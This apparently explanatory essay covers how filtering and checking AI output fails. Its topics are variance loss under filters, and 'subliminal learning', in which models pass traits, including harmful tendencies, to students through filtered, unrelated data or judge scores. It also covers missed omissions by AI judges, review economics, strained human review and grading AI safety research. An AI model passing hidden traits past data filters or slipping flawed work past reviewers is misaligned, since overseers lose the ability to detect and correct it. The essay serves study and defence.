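Even lenient filters can remove much of the variety over time if they favour typical examples. Qiao and colleagues proved that the loss is quick at first and then slows. Suppose such a filter removes only the 10% of samples furthest from the average of a bell curve, and the developer keeps all earlier data and adds an equally large filtered set each round. The variance falls to about 45% of its original value after ten rounds and 20% after 100. If each filtered set replaces the earlier data, less than 1% is left after ten rounds.

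Qiao and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies when a developer deliberately selects the outputs people prefer. If most readers like cheerful, well-organised answers, repeated selection for popularity will remove other kinds of answer, including some that a minority of readers need.

Developers can reduce the loss by filtering each recognisable group separately, letting a random share of outputs skip the filter, or using several different models. Hodel and West found that using more models slowed the decline more than either adding 10% original text to each round or making the outputs more random, but they did not test a filter.

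### Traits that no filter sees

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. They called this *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. *Mechanist* (2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and have it produce unrelated data such as number sequences. They discard anything with a possible link to the trait. They then fine-tune a "student" with the same base model as the teacher on the remaining data, and test whether the student has acquired the trait.

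Student models sometimes picked up a teacher model's preferences after training only on numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one such student, which answered a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. They also found that harmful tendencies could spread in the same way.

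The shared base model matters because of how training works. Suppose that the teacher differs from the base model by a small change Δ in its parameters. Let J describe how the base model's outputs on the training examples respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ. A student that starts from the same base and learns to match those outputs takes a first step proportional to JᵀJΔ. The part of this step that points in the direction of the teacher's change is proportional to

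ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. So whatever the examples are about, the first step can't move the student away from the teacher, and it usually moves the student closer. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for small steps. A student with a different base model has a different J, so the argument no longer applies, and in their experiments the trait generally did not transfer between different base models.

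Filtering the text fails here because the trait lies in slight statistical preferences across thousands of number sequences, each of which may be valid. Many training loops also meet the shared-base condition, since developers often train a model on its own filtered outputs or those of a closely related model.

Later studies found the effect in more settings, but its strength varied. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) observed it in all eight new tasks it tested, but when the task was to write summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely and a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed traits through several generations of models and found that they faded slowly.

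A judge can transmit a trait too. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the student trained only on its own outputs and received only scores from the judge, yet it picked up the judge's hidden preference. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference between this judge's scores and those of a judge without the preference. They also detected no transfer from a judge that had the same preference but was built on another model.

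Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends. Many of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that this method produces the effect. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites other researchers who also found the effect only with LoRA but consider that dependence part of the mechanism. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the results with GPT models can't show whether the effect occurs without LoRA.

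A developer can lower the risk by choosing a generator and a judge whose base model differs from the student's, which also helps against self-preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* proposes a way to detect and block the transfer without making the student worse at its task, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proposes another control. The developer also has to test how the trained student behaves, because inspecting the data is not enough.

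### What is missing from a long report

Models that judge long reports often accept too little evidence. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* describes models that counted a requirement as fully met when they found only partial support for it. For example, a report that should compare five treatments might pass after discussing three.

Omissions are also harder to find than contradictions, because nothing on the page looks wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) removed necessary premises from chains of reasoning and asked models to judge which chains were flawed. With a general instruction, the judge caught 31% of the omissions. With a list of error types it caught 79%, and in both cases it wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains. When told to look specifically for omissions, it caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound chains.

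Suppose that 20 of 100 reports have a serious omission. At those rates, the judge with the list of error types would flag about 32 reports, and half of them would have a serious omission. The judge that looked only for omissions would flag 58, and 18 of them would have one. A person using the second judge would have to read 26 more reports to find two more with serious omissions.

### When checking costs more than it is worth

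Let s be the share of outputs that are good, V the value of a good one, and c the cost of checking one output. If nobody can use an output without checking it, and the check makes no mistakes, checking pays only if

sV > c.

If a good report is worth $300 and an expert needs $60 worth of time to check each report, good or bad, then checking is worth the cost only if more than 20% of the reports are good.

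Checks that make mistakes need a higher share. If the expert accepts a share t of the good reports and a share f of the bad ones, and each accepted bad report does harm H, the condition becomes

tsV − f(1 − s)H > c.

When 30% of reports are good, a perfect check earns $30 per report, but a check with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 loses $7 per report if H is $200.

Cheap AI writing can lower s even as it increases the number of good outputs. In the table, an organisation with a perfect expert receives 100 reports before AI and 1,000 afterwards. The last column adds an AI judge that costs $1 per report and passes 80% of good reports and 20% of bad ones to the expert:

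| | Before AI | With AI, expert checks all | With AI, judge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reports | 30 of 100 | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Reports the expert checks | 100 | 1,000 | 260 |
| Good reports found | 30 | 100 | 80 |
| Value of good reports | $9,000 | $30,000 | $24,000 |
| Cost of checking | $6,000 | $60,000 | $16,600 |
| Net result | $3,000 | −$30,000 | $7,400 |

The organisation has more than three times as many good reports as before, but loses money if its expert reads everything. Even a mediocre AI judge makes the work worthwhile again. The 20 good reports the judge rejects will probably be unusual or written in a style it scores poorly.

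Some outputs are useful even if nobody checks them. Compared with using every output unchecked, a perfect check prevents an average of (1 − s)H in harm per output, where s is the share of outputs that are good and H is the harm from a bad one. The check is worth its cost, c, only if (1 − s)H is greater than c. If H = $200 and c = $60, an organisation should check when fewer than 70% of outputs are good. Above 70%, accepting the bad outputs is cheaper, unless they do much more harm than expected.

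### Reviewers under strain

The online archive arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals publish them, relies on volunteer moderators. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. From October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap until the archive has better tools and a better idea of what is reasonable for authors who use AI.

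A limit on submissions reduces the number of papers to check, and it may raise the share of good ones if authors send only their best work. But it applies equally to careful and careless authors. Avasthi (2026) objects that the pace of published science now depends on how much time moderators have. Avasthi also points out that rejected papers count towards the limit.

In May 2026, arXiv also announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence that they did not check AI-written text. The ban shifts some of the checking to authors, who can often do it with less effort. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. It would be much harder for a moderator to prove that nobody checked an argument than to prove that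 a reference doesn't exist.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 code changes by 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company reached that goal, measured in code changes per developer, after ten months. By then, AI had written about 90% of the changes.

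The number of changes had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many changes. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. By these figures, about nine times as many changes as before went through without human review.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It also suggests that much of the earlier review was not needed to prevent obvious failures. But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were now reading the code. The researchers caution that their measures miss defects, outages and code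 that will be hard to maintain.

Other organisations show similar strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes with traceable AI use as they had on code in early 2024. They wrote 46% as many on other changes, so they gave less attention to human code as well.

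AI-written code may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human code. He et al. found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to approval.

AI review relieves only part of this problem. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they checked whether AI comments on a change were valid. The results did not support the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulties of reviewing more code. Teams with more code to review may be more likely to use AI reviewers, so the survey can't show whether those reviewers helped.

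### Safety research that is hard to grade

Companies hope that AI will do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. Some of this work is easy to check, such as a change meant to make a program run faster. It is much harder to check an argument that a training method will still work on far more capable models, because nobody can test the method on those models in advance.

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that people could supervise alignment research done by AI because evaluating research is generally easier than producing it. A reviewer may recognise that a method works even if they could never have invented it. Joe Carlsmith is also cautiously hopeful in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He distinguishes experimental safety research, which people can evaluate much like other experiments, from conceptual research, where experts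 often disagree about what counts as good work. AI that was reliable at experimental research could help people find better ways to check conceptual research.

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth worries mainly that AI will produce "slop", meaning plausible work with flaws that neither the model nor its users notice, and that a company will rely on that work when building a much more powerful system. This can happen without anyone intending it. If researchers select the proposals that convince them most, they will also select for whatever makes a flawed proposal convincing, just as the strictest filter selected for the trick.

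The evidence so far supports each side in part. A proof checker verifies theorems that few people could have proved, as Leike's argument would predict. But the medical image models had to solve much the same problem again to check an answer, and usually repeated their mistake. Human experts can still recognise weak research in some cases, as METR's staff did when reviewing AI-designed tests.

The break-even condition is hard to apply to this research because, without a reliable way to grade the work, nobody knows what share of it is good or how many bad results are accepted. A good result could be extremely valuable, and accepting a bad one could be extremely harmful. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes auditing how well people understand AI-made research. Researchers could also plant known flaws in some papers and count how many the reviewers find,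 as Song did with code. That would measure how often reviewers catch the kinds of flaws people already know how to plant, but they could catch unfamiliar flaws much less often.
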